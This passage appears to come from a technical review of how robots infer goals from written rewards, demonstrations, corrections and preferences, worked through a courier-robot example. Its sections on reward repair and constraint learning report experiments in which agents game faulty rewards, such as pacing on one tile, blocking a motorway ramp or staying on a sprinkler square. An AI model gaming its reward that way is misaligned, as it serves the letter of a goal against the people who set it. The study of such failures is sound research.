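*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) explains that demonstrations are conditionally independent when the person does not take her earlier demonstrations into account in giving a new one. This assumption can fail in a more damaging way when the same misunderstanding shapes both the written reward and the demonstration.

Suppose the owner wrongly believes that a fence surrounds the lawn. She sees no need to mention lawns in the reward, and she takes route B because she thinks it is the only way through. Neither the reward nor the route is evidence of how she feels about lawns. But a robot with β_p = 3 and β_d = 1 would multiply their likelihoods and reach odds of about 400 to 1 for "time only" after one trip. After ten trips, the odds would be over a billion to 1 for "time and lawn", even though her belief had not changed.

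To avoid this, the robot has to include the shared cause in its hypotheses. Each hypothesis could pair a reward with a belief about the fence. The two signals are then independent given the pair, so the robot can again multiply their likelihoods. This only works for causes that the engineer thought to include.

The product also assumes that there is one true reward behind every signal, which is doubtful when an engineer writes the reward and a customer gives the demonstration. Jeon and colleagues say that the relationship between designers' and users' goals is unclear. They suggest that letting users reshape the reward may suit a home robot, but that designers of a self-driving car might need to fix some constraints in advance. If the courier's manufacturer wants speed and its customer wants an undamaged lawn, more evidence won't reveal a single reward that they share, and inference can't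 decide whose goal the robot should follow.

### Setting the two coefficients

The courier's tipping point depends on two coefficients that an engineer would have to estimate. Ghosal and colleagues observe that earlier work often left β at 1 or used the same value for every type of feedback, even though comparing two trajectories can be much easier than demonstrating one. They estimate β separately for each type in a calibration step, where they give a person a known reward to pursue, collect feedback based on it, and pick the β that makes this feedback most probable.

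In their simulations, this worked much better than β = 1 when the feedback was very noisy. They also found that overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. If a person makes no mistakes, her true reward is among the best explanations of her behaviour at any β. If she makes a mistake, the probability of that behaviour under her true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Suppose the owner wants only speed and takes route B by accident. A robot that assumes β_d = 1 will conclude that "time and lawn" is 20 times as likely as speed alone, and one that assumes β_d = 3 will conclude that it is about 8,000 times as likely.

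So they recommend guessing low. That is sound advice when there is only one kind of signal, but when two signals conflict, lowering β_d alone makes the robot trust demonstrations less and therefore hold more firmly to the stated goal. In the example with β_p = 3, halving β_d to 0.5 raises the number of trips needed to reach a tie from three to six. Halving both coefficients keeps the tie at three trips but makes the odds on either side of it less extreme. When it is unclear which signal is less reliable, lowering both is the more neutral way to be cautious.

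Ghosal and colleagues also ran a small study with seven people in a grid world, adding slippery controls to make demonstrations difficult. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations and did not harm learning from comparisons, which participants answered almost perfectly. They did not calibrate written rewards, but a researcher could do so in the same way, by giving designers a known goal and measuring how well the rewards they write achieve it. Ratner and colleagues came close to this in their studies, where participants wrote rewards to produce a given trajectory.

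### Hard constraints

If the robot assumes that people never make mistakes, a demonstration becomes a constraint on the true reward. Jeon and colleagues treat the other signals the same way. When a person states a reward, the behaviour it produces in the design environment must score at least as high under the true reward as the behaviour that any other reward the person could have written would produce there. The robot keeps only the rewards that satisfy every constraint.

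On the street with the lawn, writing "time only" limits the owner's lawn penalty to at most 3, and demonstrating route B requires it to be at least 3. Neither of our two original candidates satisfies both constraints, and only a penalty of exactly 3 does. Demonstrating the ten-minute detour on another street would require a penalty of at least 10, so no reward would satisfy both constraints.

An empty set shows the engineer that the signals conflict, but the Boltzmann version always returns a posterior. With β = 1 for both signals, the written reward and the ten-minute detour together point to a penalty of about 6.5. At that penalty, the owner would have made two separate mistakes of 3.5 points each. The engineer can't tell from the posterior alone that even the best candidate explains the evidence badly.

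The hard version, however, permanently rules out the true reward after one careless trip. It also gives a hundred identical demonstrations the same weight as one.

Jeon and colleagues used hard constraints in a case study that combined three kinds of signal. A robot arm had to move between two positions efficiently while keeping suitable distances from a person and a table. Each reward assigned a weight to each of these three concerns, and the researchers approximated the possible rewards with 1,371 points spread over part of the surface of a sphere.

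The first signal was a stated reward with equal weights on all three concerns, which produced the desired motion in two training environments. Many of the 1,371 candidates were consistent with it, but some of those produced motions that brought the arm too close to the person or the table in two test environments. Next, the robot proposed an inefficient motion close to the table, and the person improved it. This correction ruled out the candidates under which staying near the table was worth a large loss of efficiency. Finally, the robot showed two motions and the person picked the more efficient one. Every remaining candidate then produced the right motion in all four environments.

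The case study shows how signals can complement each other. The stated reward narrowed down the possible rewards the most, and the other two signals settled trade-offs that the training environments had left open. But the case study can't show how to handle a contradiction, because Jeon and colleagues chose a true reward in advance and derived every signal from it without errors, so the true reward satisfied every constraint by design. If someone had bumped the arm by accident and the procedure had treated that as an improvement, it might have eliminated the true reward without anyone noticing.

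### The choice between signals

A person who can give several kinds of feedback also reveals something by choosing among them. Jeon and colleagues call this choice the meta-choice. If a person switches off a robot when she could have corrected its path, that suggests none of the available corrections would have been good enough. The robot could not draw that conclusion if switching it off had been her only option.

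This is another way for conditional independence to fail. Jeon and colleagues think the assumption is reasonable when an engineer asks for one type of feedback at a time, but not when the person is free to pick. Their remedy is to add a further Boltzmann choice:

P(type i | r) = exp(β₀ · Vᵢ(r)) / Σ exp(β₀ · Vⱼ(r))

Vᵢ(r) is the average true reward of the behaviour the person would choose if she used feedback type i, allowing for her mistakes. The sum runs over the types j available to her. The coefficient β₀, her meta-rationality, measures how good she is at picking the best type. The robot multiplies the probability that she picks type i by the usual likelihood of the particular signal she gave.

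They tested this in a simulated grid world where a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding lava. A simulated person could either switch the robot off or correct its path. In one layout, every possible correction led through lava, so switching off was the better choice. A robot that took the meta-choice into account became more confident that lava was bad than one that ignored the meta-choice. In the other layout, correcting the path was the better choice, and the robot that accounted for the meta-choice could also learn that reaching the goal was important, since the person had chosen not to switch it off. This robot did better in new environments, and its advantage grew with β₀.

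Jeon and colleagues then gave the robot the wrong value of β₀. The robot did worst when the person picked feedback types at random but it assumed she had picked carefully. Its beliefs were then far from what they should have been, and it lost much more reward. When the person was at least moderately careful, misjudging β₀ did little harm to the robot's beliefs. They conclude that the robot should ignore the meta-choice if the person seems bad at making it. The true β₀ did not always give the lowest regret, which they attribute to β₀ also affecting how often the person gives each type of feedback.

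In the courier example, the owner's decision to demonstrate a route instead of rewriting the reward (the meta-choice) is no evidence about whether she cares about the lawn. With either type of feedback, she is choosing between route A and route B, and a mistake loses her 3 points under both candidate rewards. Any advantage of one type over the other is therefore equally large whether or not she cares about the lawn. The meta-choice would be evidence if one type of feedback could achieve something that the other couldn't, as with the off switch.

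Jeon and colleagues also note that people may take their own effort into account. An owner who can't program may demonstrate route B and leave the "time only" reward in place because she doesn't know how to change it. A robot that ignored this would take the unchanged reward as a sign that she still endorses it.

### Adding rewards instead of multiplying likelihoods

Many methods combine sources without multiplying likelihoods. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) describes a robot that infers what people want from the state in which they have left their surroundings. For example, if a carpet on the way to the door is pristine, people have probably been avoiding it. The method adds the inferred reward to a written one:

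final reward = inferred reward + λ × written reward

Suppose the courier robot infers a lawn penalty of 6 from the owner's behaviour and adds the stated reward, "time only", with weight λ. The time saved by route A is worth 3 × (1 + λ) points, and avoiding the lawn is worth 6. The robot takes route B if λ is below 1 and route A if it is above 1, but the method gives the engineer no way to choose λ.

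The paper also tests a version that centres a normal prior on the written reward. According to the paper, this may look like a principled Bayesian method, but the two rewards still conflict. The width of the prior takes over the role of λ. Both versions take the written weights at face value, so the owner's zero weight on lawns counts against a lawn penalty even if the street she wrote the reward for had no lawn.

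In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) studied how to combine types of feedback on a larger scale, using deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks represent the reward and the policy. They simulated six types of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (scores for groups of similar states and actions) and comparisons between descriptions. They trained a separate reward model on 10,000 pieces of each type and tested the models in ten environments, including simulated walking robots and highway driving. Descriptions generally gave the best results, though demonstrations did best in a swimming task.

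They then combined the six models in two ways, either averaging their predictions or giving more weight to the models that were more certain. They judged a model's certainty by how closely several versions of it agreed. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the combination matched the best single type of feedback. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, it did no better than the average single type, and sometimes worse.

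One reason, suggested by preliminary experiments in HalfCheetah, is that a plain average can't discount a bad source. Corrections were the weakest type of feedback in those experiments. Every pair of types without corrections did better than either type alone, while a combination of four types that included them did relatively poorly. Weighting by certainty doesn't fully solve this, because several versions of a model can agree with each other even when the feedback is wrong. For example, a person who always takes the long way round would give the model very consistent data.

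Averaging also assumes that different models' predictions are on the same scale, and Metz and colleagues had to rescale them in those preliminary experiments. They also found that a reward learned from demonstrations could correlate poorly with the true reward and still train a robot to perform almost as well as the expert. This is a good reason to compare rewards by the behaviour they produce, as the likelihood for a stated reward does.

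They trained the reward model to prefer each demonstration to random behaviour, because this worked better than comparing it with other imperfect attempts. However, this comparison can hide a conflict with the stated goal that an engineer needs to see. In the courier example, suppose the random alternative is a 20-minute wander that crosses the lawn. Route B beats it by 15 points under "time only" and by 21 points under "time and lawn", so the demonstration fits both candidates almost perfectly. The contradiction disappears because route A is no longer in the choice set.

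### The product at scale

Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, returned to the product of likelihoods and made it practical for neural networks. They trained one network to output a mean and a variance for the reward of each action in each state, which together approximate the posterior. Comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops each have their own likelihood, and all depend on the same reward. The engineer doesn't have to choose a weight for each type of feedback, because the weights follow from the amount of data and the assumptions about noise, such as β.

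On the scale used to score the trained policies, 100 was roughly the result of training on the true reward and 0 was random behaviour. In two grid worlds and a simulated moon landing, averaging separately trained models scored 54.9, 47.3 and 59.9 respectively, while joint inference with all four types of feedback scored 100, 95.3 and 93.5. This is much stronger support for combining evidence before estimating a reward, but more feedback was not always better, since demonstrations alone scored 115.7 in the moon landing.

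Baur and colleagues also checked what happens when the model is wrong about how noisy the feedback is. In two of the grid worlds, the combined method kept at least 90% of its score when they corrupted only the comparisons, only the ratings or only the stops, because the other types of feedback made up for the bad one. When they made the demonstrations noisier than the model assumed, the score fell to 38% of its original value in one grid world and 50% in the other. Corrupting all four types at once did about as much harm.

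This is striking because each grid world had only one demonstration, against 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. The reason is probably that the likelihood treats every step of a demonstration as a separate careful choice, so one overtrusted walk counts as many confident signals, even though they all come from the same person on the same occasion. The runs varied a lot, but the drop is too large to be due to chance.

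The errors in these tests were random, and a program generated all the feedback. None of the four types of feedback was a written reward, so the experiments do not measure how well the product resolves a conflict between a goal and a demonstration. They do suggest that when the goal is right, assuming too much care in the demonstration is more dangerous than assuming too little. If the courier scores its owner's walk street by street and assumes she chose each turn with care, a single absent-minded trip could overturn a goal she wrote correctly.

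## Correcting the stated reward from behaviour that departs from it

A robot that combines likelihoods starts with many candidate rewards and treats the stated reward as one clue about which is true. That is often more doubt than the situation calls for. An owner who writes "time only" usually does want her parcel to arrive quickly, but she has left something out. Two kinds of method therefore keep the stated reward and infer only the missing part, either as a set of prohibitions or as a learned correction added to the stated reward.

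### Prohibitions that explain a detour

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) assumes that the stated reward is right and that the demonstrator also obeys constraints that the reward leaves out. A constraint rules out a state, an action, or anything that produces a given feature. In the paper's example, a general model of a car allows speeds up to 500 km/h, but a particular road may have a speed limit of 100 km/h, and a particular engine may be too weak to accelerate as hard as the model allows.

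The likelihood of a set D of N demonstrations under constraints C is

P(D | C) = Π exp(β · r(ξ)) / Z(C)ᴺ

Z(C) = Σ exp(β · r(ξ′))

The product is over the demonstrations, the sum is over every trajectory ξ′ that C allows, and r is the stated reward. If any demonstration violates C, the likelihood is zero.

This approach uses the Boltzmann formula but keeps the reward fixed and shrinks the choice set until the behaviour makes sense, whereas most methods keep the choice set fixed and vary the reward. On this reading, the owner took the five-minute route because the two-minute one was for some reason not open to her.

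The numerator is the same for every C that allows the demonstrations, so the likelihood depends only on Z(C) and rises as Z(C) falls. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the set of trajectories with the highest total probability under the stated reward without removing any demonstration.

Taken literally, that rule would ban everything that nobody demonstrated. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by considering only simple bans (one state, one action or one feature) and adding them one at a time. Each round, the procedure discards every candidate that some demonstration breaks, then adds the one that removes the most remaining probability. It stops when a new ban barely improves the fit, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the demonstrated trajectories and those the model now predicts. This greedy procedure may not find the best combination, but Scobee and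 Sastry prove that i greedy bans remove at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)ⁱ of the probability that the best i bans could remove, a fraction that never falls below about 63%.

As a worked example, suppose the courier has a third route that takes 3 minutes and goes through a car park. The owner states the goal as "time only" and demonstrates route B once, and β is 1.

| Route | Minutes | Expected under "time only" | After banning the lawn | After also banning the car park |
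|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (lawn) | 2 | 70.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Car park | 3 | 25.9% | 88.1% | 0% |
| B (streets only) | 5 | 3.5% | 11.9% | 100% |

Banning the lawn removes 70.5% of the probability and banning the car park removes 25.9%, so the robot bans the lawn first. It then gives the car park route a probability of 88.1%, so it bans the car park next. It can't ban the streets on route B because the demonstration uses them.

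### How little the demonstrations weigh

If a ban removes a share p of the trajectories that the model currently expects, the KL divergence falls by −ln(1 − p). Scobee and Sastry's stopping rule used a threshold of 0.1, so their procedure accepts any permitted ban that removes more than about 9.5% of the probability. The number of demonstrations doesn't appear in this calculation. The demonstrations only determine which bans are permitted, so a hundred trips along route B produce the same two bans as one trip.

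The procedure can also produce a false ban when nothing contradicts the stated goal. Suppose the owner wants only speed and demonstrates route A once. Banning the car park would still remove 25.9% of the probability, so the robot would ban it. More varied demonstrations protect against this. An owner who wants only speed uses the car park on about a quarter of her trips, so the chance that she never uses it in ten trips is about 5%.

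Scobee and Sastry found the same pattern in simulation. Given 100 demonstrations on a nine-by-nine grid with hidden constraints, the procedure correctly identified banned features, actions and states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because nobody heading for the bottom-right corner would make that move. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, its predictions matched the demonstrations closely, but many of the bans it inferred were false.

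Scobee and Sastry also tested the procedure on 16 volunteers who walked round an obstacle on the floor. They learned the stated reward from walks across the same space without the obstacle, rather than writing it by hand. The procedure found the obstacle, though not every square of it, and also banned three free squares. This is decent evidence that detours reveal obstacles. It's weaker evidence that they reveal preferences, since nobody wants to walk through an obstacle, but some people who mildly dislike crossing a lawn will cross it when they are late.

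The formula also treats what a demonstrator can't do the same as what they mustn't do, as in the engine and speed limit examples. If builders had fenced off the lawn on the day of the demonstration, the robot would infer that the lawn was forbidden and keep avoiding it after the fence came down.

A more serious weakness is that the procedure can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, a limitation Scobee and Sastry acknowledge. Suppose the owner takes route B ten times and cuts across the lawn once. That one crossing rules out a lawn ban but not a car park ban, so the robot bans the car park and takes the fastest remaining route, which is across the lawn. A robot that instead inferred a lawn penalty with the Boltzmann formula, leaving the car park aside, would go round the lawn. It would settle on a penalty of about 5.3 points, because that makes route B ten times as likely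 as route A.

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) relaxes the method to allow for actions with uncertain results. Because a careful person can then end up somewhere forbidden by bad luck, the paper replaces each ban on a state with a limit on the probability of entering it. Roughly speaking, the procedure sets each limit at the highest risk that any demonstration took. In a simulated grid where one move in ten slipped in a random direction, 100 demonstrations were enough for it to choose five true constraints before a false one, which lay at the edge of the area that the demonstrations covered. This version allows for accidents, but a single reckless step in any demonstration permanently raises the limit.

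### Learned constraints for continuous control

Checking candidate bans one by one is impossible when a robot's position and movements are continuous. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) replaces the list of candidates with a neural network ζ that scores each state-action pair between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). A trajectory's score is the product of the scores of its steps.

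Training alternates between two stages. First, a policy learns to maximise the stated reward while keeping almost entirely to what ζ allows. Then ζ changes in the direction

average over demonstrations of ∇ log ζ(ξ) − average over the policy's trajectories of ∇ log ζ(ξ)

The first term raises the score ζ wherever the demonstrator goes, and the second lowers it wherever the robot goes. Where both go, the two terms cancel. The score therefore falls in places that the stated reward makes attractive but the demonstrator avoids. A further term pushes all scores towards 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible.

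One of their tests is a case of reward hacking. An agent is meant to travel clockwise round a track and earns 3 points each time it moves onto a marked tile. Under this stated reward, it earns more by stepping back and forth on a single tile than by completing laps. After learning from an expert that went round the track, the agent went round it too. The other tests used two simulated robots, a two-legged runner and a four-legged walker whose state is described by 113 numbers. Both move backwards more easily than forwards, and the hidden constraint forbade going too far back. The method matched the expert in all three environments. A simple classifier, trained to tell the expert's behaviour from the unconstrained agent's, did much worse.

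A third method, which adapted an imitation technique to learn a term log ζ and added it to the stated reward, did just as well in these tests. The methods differed when Anwar and colleagues applied the constraints learned on the four-legged robot to two other robots, a simple point robot with a different reward and a four-legged robot with two disabled legs. Only the constraints from their own method let the new robots reach expert performance. With the other two sets of constraints, the robots broke no rules but earned less than an agent that ignored the rules, which suggests that those sets forbade too much.

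This matters for correcting goals because a correction that works only for the robot that learned it may just describe that robot's habits. However, the experiments have a large gap. They don't test careless demonstrators, since the experts were trained policies that always respected the constraints.

### Repairing a reward with a correction term

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, describe Preference-Based Reward Repair. It writes the true reward as the stated reward plus a correction g, which a neural network learns for each transition (a state, an action and the state that follows):

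true reward = stated reward + g

Any reward can be written like this, so the equation adds no assumptions. If the stated reward is wrong about only a few transitions, g should be simpler than a whole reward.

The evidence is a set of preferences between trajectories, not demonstrations. In each round, the robot trains a policy on the current corrected reward, then runs both that policy and a reference policy, which is some existing behaviour that need not be good. A person says which trajectory of each pair is better, and the robot refits g to all the answers so far.

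The answers alone don't determine g. Suppose the robot takes route A, the reference policy takes route B, and the owner prefers B. The stated reward ranks A higher by 3 points. The correction could add more than 3 points to B or take more than 3 points off A, and either would fit the answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think the second is usually right, because most known cases of reward hacking involve a reward that overrates something. So they add two terms to the ordinary preference loss:

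loss = L_pref + λ₁ × average over D⁺ of [g(ξ₁)² + g(ξ₂)²] + λ₂ × average over D⁻ of g(ξ_preferred)²

L_pref is small when the corrected reward agrees with the person's answers under the Boltzmann formula for two options. D⁺ holds the pairs that the original stated reward already ranked as the person did, and D⁻ holds the rest. The total correction along a trajectory ξ is g(ξ). The λ₁ term discourages any correction to the pairs in D⁺. The λ₂ term discourages raising the reward of the trajectory the person preferred, so the least penalised way to fix a wrong ranking is to lower the reward of the other trajectory. Both weights shrink as agreeing pairs accumulate, so that enough answers can override the assumption behind these terms.

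In the courier's case, the first answer pushes g for route A below −3, which makes the route through the car park the best one under the corrected reward. The robot tries it, and the owner compares it with route B. If she doesn't mind car parks, she prefers the shorter trip, as the stated reward does, so g stays near zero for both and the robot settles on the three-minute route. Constraint inference from a single trip along route B would have banned the car park route. The extra question improves on this because the owner judges the car park directly, so the robot doesn't have to guess why she hadn't used it.

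### Four broken rewards

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks that researchers use to study reward hacking.

| Task | Fault in the stated reward | What a policy trained on it does | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps restrictions high when infections are low | 6,241 |
| Dosing insulin | Favours low treatment costs | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
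| Steering automated cars near a motorway ramp | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | Blocks the ramp so that traffic on the motorway stays fast | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | Pays for a sprinkler square that makes tomatoes look watered | Goes to the sprinkler and stays there | 361 |

The experiments compared reward repair with methods that learn a reward from preferences alone, with residual reward modelling (a technique from the same period that learns a correction using only the ordinary preference loss), and with policies that optimise a reward while staying close to the reference policy. After two rounds, reward repair was clearly ahead of every alternative on three tasks and level with one of them on the traffic task. By the end it matched or beat all of them on every task. These results came from three random seeds, which is few for methods this unstable, but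 they held up in a later check with nine. In that check, repair was significantly better than each alternative at some point on every task except traffic, and no alternative significantly beat it once feedback had begun.

The tomato task shows why a stated reward is worth keeping. After 1,800 comparisons, a method trained on preferences alone had learned that people prefer trips that visit more tomato squares. It rewarded the agent for entering one, so the agent stayed at one tomato. The agent trained with residual reward modelling kept returning to the tomatoes on the way to the sprinkler and never explored the rest.

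Using only the ordinary preference loss instead of the unusual one gave lower and less stable results on all four tasks. In the tomato grid, the ordinary loss raised the reward of whatever the reference policy did, so the agent copied that policy and ignored the other tomatoes.

The method depends less than one might expect on the stated reward being overoptimistic. In the insulin task, the stated reward already penalised good treatment because it was expensive, and repair still did better than the alternatives. In a version of the tomato task that penalised visits to three tomatoes, repair eventually succeeded but needed more comparisons. It failed when the starting reward was a random neural network, so it needs a stated reward that carries some information about the goal.

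All the preference judgements came from a program with access to the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that collecting this many from experts would be prohibitively expensive, and 6,241 judgements per round about pandemic policy is far more than anyone would ask of a panel. So "fewer preferences" means fewer than other methods use, but still a large number.

The experiments used demonstrations only indirectly. On three tasks, the reference policy was a clone of recorded or simulated expert behaviour. Performance hardly changed when the researchers replaced it with a randomly initialised policy, which means the information came from the judgements rather than the demonstrations. The results are good evidence that a partly wrong reward is worth repairing, but they provide very little evidence about how well a robot could repair it from demonstrations.

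### Forbidding and re-ranking

A ban is the same as an infinite penalty. Once the lawn is banned, the courier will go round it even if the detour takes an hour, and if the streets are closed it has no permitted route. With a correction of −6 for crossing the lawn, the courier avoids it when the detour adds less than 6 minutes and crosses it otherwise.

Bans also misrepresent what attracts a demonstrator. Suppose the owner demonstrates a ten-minute path along the river because she wants the robot to take customers' dogs past the water. Constraint inference can explain this only by ruling out quicker routes, so it bans the lawn, the car park and then the streets on route B. The robot will take the river path in this neighbourhood, but in another it will avoid lawns and car parks for no reason and won't favour rivers. A correction term can give the river a positive value.

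The loss used in reward repair gives up some of this flexibility because it lowers the reward of the rejected option before raising that of the preferred one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues construct a small example in which this leaves the robot stuck. In the courier case, suppose the owner would most like a six-minute path through a park. The reference policy never takes it, and the robot never tries it because the stated reward scores it below the other routes. The owner prefers the robot's car park route to route B, and the stated reward also ranks it higher, so no answer prompts a correction. The method guarantees only that, once the policy stops changing, it will be at least as good as the reference policy, provided that the person's judgements are free of error and cover every pair of trajectories the two policies could produce. A version with additional exploration has a stronger guarantee,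 but the experiments omitted that exploration because it is intractable on tasks like these.

Bans have their own advantage when the missing rule is absolute and applies to different machines. A robot with a different reward can obey the same speed limit, as Anwar and colleagues' transfer results illustrate.

### If the demonstration was the mistake

Both methods assume that the person's behaviour or judgement is right and that the stated reward is missing something. Checking whether the demonstrator is reliable is a separate problem, but the two methods fail differently when she isn't.

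A single trip can easily lead constraint inference to the wrong result. Suppose the owner wanted only speed but took route B absent-mindedly. Her trip had a 3.5% probability under "time only" and a 100% probability under two bans, so the procedure picks the bans. Adding a ban that no observed trip breaks never lowers the likelihood, so only the stopping rule keeps the robot from treating every slip as obedience to a hidden rule. This mistake is easy to undo, because one later trip across the lawn removes the lawn ban. But if the owner does mind the lawn and crosses it once by accident, no number of careful trips afterwards will restore the ban while the accident stays in the data.

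In reward repair, a wrong answer moves the correction by a limited amount, and later answers can outweigh it. The stated reward also has some protection, because the loss discourages corrections to pairs that the stated reward already ranks as the person does. In the tomato grid, a slight increase in random errors did no harm. Doubling the noise, which meant that an answer that had been right 90% of the time was right only 75% of the time, did cause harm. Repeated errors in one direction still add up, as they do with demonstrations.

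### The designer's authority over the goal

There is also a case for keeping a stated goal unchanged when behaviour contradicts it, even if the behaviour is good evidence that the goal is wrong. Jeon and colleagues describe a view in which a written reward is "merely a source of information" about what people want. A designer responsible for what the machine does may reasonably want the written reward to be more than that. Jeon and colleagues suggest that the designers of a self-driving car might need to fix some constraints in advance.

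One reason for caution about correcting the goal is that the designer approved the robot's behaviour under the goal she wrote, and after learning a correction the robot may behave in ways that nobody has checked. The correction can also be fragile. In the insulin task, a new policy trained on the repaired reward eventually got worse when training ran much longer than it had during repair.

Another problem is who controls the data. If the courier learns bans from everyone who walks its route, a neighbour overrules the owner by cutting across the lawn once. Neither method represents who is entitled to change the goal.

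Safety rules are especially likely to be wrongly corrected, because the reasons behind them seldom show up in ordinary behaviour. Suppose the designer penalises passing within a metre of a parked car, in case a door opens. People squeeze past parked cars every day, usually without a door opening, so a robot that learned a correction from their judgements could cancel the penalty entirely. Constraint inference couldn't, because it can add rules but can't remove the designer's. That limit is useful in a safety-critical system, although extra bans aren't always safe. For example, a courier robot that must never touch the lawn can't swerve onto it to avoid a child.

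The natural reply is to let the robot adapt within limits that the designer sets. Scobee and Sastry's method makes this simple, because the engineer chooses the candidate bans. They suggest using a library of plausible constraints to avoid overfitting, but the library would also limit what the robot can learn from behaviour. If it lists lawns and flower beds but not car parks, the robot learns one ban instead of two from a single trip along route B.

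The designer could cap the size of the correction term. If the total correction for a trip can't exceed 1 point in either direction, no amount of evidence will make the courier switch from route A to route B, because at most route A falls from −2 to −3 and route B rises from −5 to −4. With a cap of 10, enough evidence could make the courier switch. The cap has to apply to the whole trajectory, because small changes add up. A limit of one point per step would allow a shift of up to 5,760 points over the insulin task, before discounting.

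A third option is to keep the robot close to behaviour that the designer has already approved. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared their method with policies of this kind, and their method performed better. They argue that when the approved behaviour is mediocre, staying close to it limits how good the robot can become.

Somebody has to write all these limits, and that is difficult. Anwar and colleagues observe that the main task is often easy to put into a reward, while the things the robot should not do along the way are hard to specify. Fixed limits require the designer to write the part she is worst at specifying. The reply is therefore strongest for a short list of rules that she already knows and can state precisely, such as staying off the road, while the robot learns about lawns and flower beds.

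Even then, a fixed rule works like filtering demonstrations by the stated reward. If customers demonstrate crossing the road every day, the robot ignores every demonstration. That is the right response if the designer knew something about the traffic that the customers don't, but if she marked a footpath as a road by mistake, no number of demonstrations will correct the error.

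## Whether the goal or the demonstration is at fault

Constraint inference and reward repair both assume by default that the person meant what she did. In the combined likelihoods, β determines how much to trust her demonstrations, and the engineer sets it beforehand. A robot could instead judge each demonstration as it arrives, and give little weight to any that none of its candidate rewards can explain.

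### Estimating β from the demonstration

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, built a method on this idea. They treat β as a second unknown, which they call situational confidence, and infer it together with the reward:

P(r, β | ξ) ∝ P(ξ | r, β) × P(r, β)

The robot still uses the Boltzmann formula as the likelihood, but it now assigns a probability to every pair of a candidate reward and a value of β. Because β = 0 means random choice, a demonstration that the robot attributes to β = 0 doesn't change its beliefs about the reward.

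β depends on the units of reward, so Bobu and colleagues fix the scale by giving every weight vector a length of 1. The courier example fixes it by having one point always stand for one minute.

Suppose the courier's routes are A, B and the ten-minute river path. The robot considers only two candidate goals, "time only" and "time and lawn", and thinks they are equally likely. It also thinks β is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.1 or 1. The owner again demonstrates the river path for the sake of customers' dogs, a motive that neither candidate includes.

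| β | Chance of the river path under "time only" | Chance under "time and lawn" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 31.9% | 32.6% |
| 0.1 | 20.5% | 25.8% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.6% |

A robot that fixed β at 1 would use only the last row, where "time and lawn" explains the trip 20 times as well as "time only". Both explain it very badly, but a robot with a fixed β only compares them with each other. A robot that adds up each column gets odds of about 1.1 to 1. After five trips along the river, the first robot's odds in favour of "time and lawn" are more than three million to 1, and the second robot's are about 1.3 to 1.

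The second robot can still learn from trips that make sense. After five demonstrations of route B, its odds are about 90 to 1 for "time and lawn", and it assigns about 97% probability to β = 1. But it learns more slowly than a robot that is sure of β = 1. After one trip along route B, its odds are 2.4 to 1, while the other robot's are 20 to 1.

Bobu and colleagues suggest several things a robot could do when its confidence is low. If the most probable β is below some threshold for every candidate reward, as in the river example, it could stop and ask. It could discard the input and carry on. Or it could plan with its updated beliefs, which have barely changed.

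### Tests on a robot arm

To test this on demonstrations, the researchers asked 12 people to guide a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf down to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model included three features (the efficiency of the motion, the cup's distance from the table and its distance from the laptop), 19 possible weightings of them, and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100. The researchers approximated the infinite choice set with 1,500 computed trajectories, which they say works well in practice but has no theoretical justification.

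When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations produced high confidence. The other two brought the cup too close to the laptop. Using all 12, the robot still found the right weighting, but the most likely β was about 1, compared with about 100 for one of the best single demonstrations.

When people tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, the robot had no feature for that distance. As intended, its belief spread evenly over all 19 weightings, at the lowest values of β, and using all 12 demonstrations lowered β further.

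Physical corrections, where someone pushes the arm while it is moving, need a faster calculation. The robot compares the push with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

u is the actual push, u\* is the smallest equivalent one, k is the number of dimensions of a push, and λ is the assumed penalty on effort. If a person pushes the arm straight down and the cup gets closer to the table, u and u\* are almost the same and β̂ is high. If she pushes mostly sideways and the cup happens to drop a little, the robot's features don't explain most of her effort, so β̂ is low. The robot turns β̂ into a probability that its features explain the push and scales its update by that probability.

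Twelve people then corrected the arm in four tasks, using both this method and one that always assumed a high β. When the robot's model included the feature they were correcting, the two methods did equally well. When it didn't, estimating β led to significantly lower regret. Participants also noticed that the robot changed fewer things they hadn't wanted changed.

But they did not rate the robot as any better at doing the task the way they wanted. Estimating β stops a robot from learning the wrong thing from a push it can't interpret, but it doesn't teach the robot the missing feature. The samples were small, and the tasks involved only a few features.

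### A careless person or a missing feature

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish between candidate rewards that lack something and a wrong Boltzmann model of the person. When a demonstration conflicts with a stated goal, this distinction matters most. If the courier's owner was daydreaming when she walked by the river, the robot should keep "time only" and ignore the trip. If she wanted the river, the stated reward is incomplete and the trip is the only sign of it. The robot's β is low in both cases, so a robot that discards every input with a low β will never detect that its goal is missing something. A low β is a good reason to stop updating the existing candidates, but not to conclude that the person made a mistake.

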